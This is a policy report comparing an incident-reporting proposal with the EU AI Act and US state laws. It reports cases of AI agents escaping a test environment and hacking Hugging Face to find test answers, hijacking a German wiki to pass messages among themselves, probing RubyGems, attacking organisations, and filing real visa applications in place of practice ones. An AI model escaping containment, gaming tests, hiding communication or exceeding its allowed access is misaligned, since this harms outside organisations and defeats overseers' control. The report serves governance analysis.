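The reports' usefulness also depends on whether they are public. If a regulator kept them secret, it could still compare them with the databases, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed up on missing reports, and researchers still couldn't resolve cases such as Hoffmann's 48 unclear ones. Dixon and Frase expect researchers to have access to the technical data but don't specify which parts of a report should be public. Publishing everything could make companies less candid about failed safeguards.

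A reasonable compromise would be to publish the basic facts, such as the date, system, sector and type of harm, and restrict the technical documents to investigators and approved researchers. The OECD wants its monitor to label news stories using the same criteria as its reporting framework, which would make the stories easier to match with official reports.

Each incident would also need a shared reference number. Without one, a database could easily count a company's report and a news story about the same event as two incidents. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme already gives each catalogued software weakness a single identifier for companies, researchers and governments to use.

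## How the proposal compares with the EU AI Act and other reporting laws

The European Union's AI Act already requires some companies to report AI incidents. CSET's 2024 brief listed the EU among the governments that had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting. The 2025 brief cites the Act only when discussing extreme harm and impact assessments and doesn't analyse its reporting duties, so the comparison below is not CSET's.

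### The two reporting duties in the Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of four kinds of harm. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

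Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose uses the Act subjects to strict duties, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider finds that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The final deadline, counted from the day the provider learns of the incident, is two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or broke EU law in a way that harms people in several countries, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

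A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first and a full one later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

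The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that Article 3(49) doesn't mention. Signatories also agree to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

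The European Commission has produced a form for each reporting duty. Its *AI Act* (2025) announcement presented a draft form and draft guidance for high-risk systems on 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November. The form for general-purpose models followed on 4 November and covers the same information as the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

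| | CSET proposal | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Harm covered | Seven types, with no minimum severity | Four types, most of which must be serious | The same four types |
| Near misses | Included | Not included | Not reportable alone; the Code asks for near-miss data related to a serious incident |
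| Who reports | Organisations, which legislators would specify | Providers | Providers |
| Who receives reports | An outside body, such as a government agency | National authorities | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | None | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Technical data | System card, model card and datasheet | No list in the Article itself | The model involved and material showing its role, under the Code |
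| Causes | Technical and other factors | The provider's own investigation | Root cause analysis, under the Code |
| Follow-up reports | No schedule | A full report after an incomplete one | Updates and a final report, under the Code |
| Investigation | An independent agency, for significant incidents | The provider, in cooperation with the authorities | No mandatory independent investigation; the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
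| Maximum fine | None proposed | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

### Where the EU duties are narrower and where they go further

The biggest difference is that CSET's proposal covers near misses. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems and staff stopped it before it did any damage, the proposal would require a report, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not, because the break-in had not led to one of the four harms.

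The EU AI Act also covers a narrower range of harm. The fake image of an explosion that briefly pushed down the US stock market is an incident under CSET's definition, but it would probably not be a serious incident under the Act, which doesn't list financial or reputational harm. According to Taylor Wessing, the criteria for property damage in the Commission's draft guidance include how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. For environmental harm, the guidance refers to EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage. These tests would keep the number of reports manageable, but authorities would learn of many problems only after serious harm.

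Fundamental rights are an exception, because Article 3(49) doesn't require a breach of them to be "serious". A case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could therefore qualify, since deciding who gets public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

The Act specifies much of the procedure that CSET leaves open. It sets deadlines but accepts incomplete first reports, which prevents a company from waiting until it has every answer. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it, whereas the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

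Under the Act, authorities can impose fines, issue warnings, restrict a product's distribution or order its withdrawal, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers of general-purpose models can also be fined for supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Penalties could make companies less candid, and the Act only partly deals with this. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, the company can still be fined for what the report reveals. The Act covers confidentiality better, since Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that the EU can share confidential information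 with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

CSET's proposal is stronger than the EU AI Act on finding out what went wrong. Its template covers which safeguards were in place, and an independent agency would check the company's account, since a company that investigates itself has an incentive to favour some explanations over others. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research organisation, notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

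### Which EU duties apply now

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will take effect in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The postponement doesn't clearly cover Article 73, because the article is in a different chapter of the Act and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would apply from August 2026. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so Article 73 appears to have little practical effect until December 2027. The guidance was also late, and at the end of May 2026 the Commission's page still had only drafts of the guidance and the form.

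For now, the EU duty that matters in practice is the one in Article 55, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance or safety. This is a particular problem for incident reporting because the provider is the first to decide whether an incident is serious.

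### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of the AI platform Hugging Face was the first major test of Article 55. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, in an isolated environment with some of its usual safety filters turned off. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

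OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta, citing the same article, write that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack.

The dispute is partly about how much harm the attack did. It didn't kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and Fischer and Presta don't think it seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. A court that followed the wording of Article 3(49) would probably want evidence of lasting damage.

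The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained. OpenAI didn't choose to test its models on a real company, so the breach fits neither category well.

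The last disagreement is over the models' release. Küsters argues that Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal model it had never released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had to report serious incidents. Andrš (2026) goes further in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover even models that companies never release publicly.

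The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol seems the simplest basis for a duty to report, since it doesn't require a new reading of "on the market". But that basis would be less convincing if the model played only a small part, and it wouldn't cover future incidents that involved only unreleased models. Such incidents are likely, because developers usually test their most capable models before release.

### The Commission's inquiries

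The Commission is also looking into Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

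*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A good incident report would already contain these basic facts. CSET's template would cover most of them through its questions about frequency, location and response.

On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the Commission could penalise the companies without deciding whether they had to report the incidents, although the research exemption might still be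 an obstacle.

Another OpenAI incident shows how uncertain the reporting duty is. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reported on 7 September that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving an incident report about it but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right.

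Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems and suggested that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

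Outside researchers found the wiki activity and made the RubyGems case public. A deadline that starts when the provider learns of an incident never starts if the provider doesn't notice it. CSET's proposal has the same weakness, although its voluntary and citizen channels would give those researchers a place to report their findings.

### What CSET's proposal would have required

Under CSET's definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The definition includes development, so it wouldn't matter whether the models were on the market or still in testing. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the attack directly to a malfunction during testing. The OECD doesn't treat such entries as its official view. Even if the damage were too slight to count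 as harm, the breach would be a near miss, since the models could have stolen or destroyed customers' data.

The template would also have collected some of the facts that were missing from the early public accounts. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open in July:

- How secure was the test environment?
- What instructions and incentives did the models have?
- How did their safeguards differ from those of public models?
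- How long did OpenAI take to detect and stop the attack?
- Had there been earlier warnings?

CSET's questions about existing safeguards and the model's technical details would cover the test environment and the differences from public models. The template has no direct questions about the models' instructions, how long detection took or earlier warnings. An independent agency could ask about these later. Küsters similarly argues for outside scrutiny and points out that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

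### Laws outside the EU

In the United States, the main reporting laws are state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will require reports within 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. All three laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the threshold. Australia's government set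 out plans for mandatory reporting in November 2026, after the Medicare breach.

The fourth category is hard to apply because, as Arnold and Llerena argue, officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer or made a catastrophe more likely until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. Even when a report is mandatory, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), they also don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep.

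No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when their models escape from tests. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

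Hoefer's main example is an incident that Anthropic itself reported to the government. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Neither the EU's definition nor the states' would clearly cover this incident. Under CSET's proposal, it could count as a near miss, depending on whether officials thought the applications could have caused harm.

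GovAI recommends that lawmakers in the EU and US states extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. CSET's definitions already allow for both. GovAI also wants lawmakers to specify what data developers must preserve and to test "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Both measures would make CSET's template more useful, but its brief doesn't propose them.
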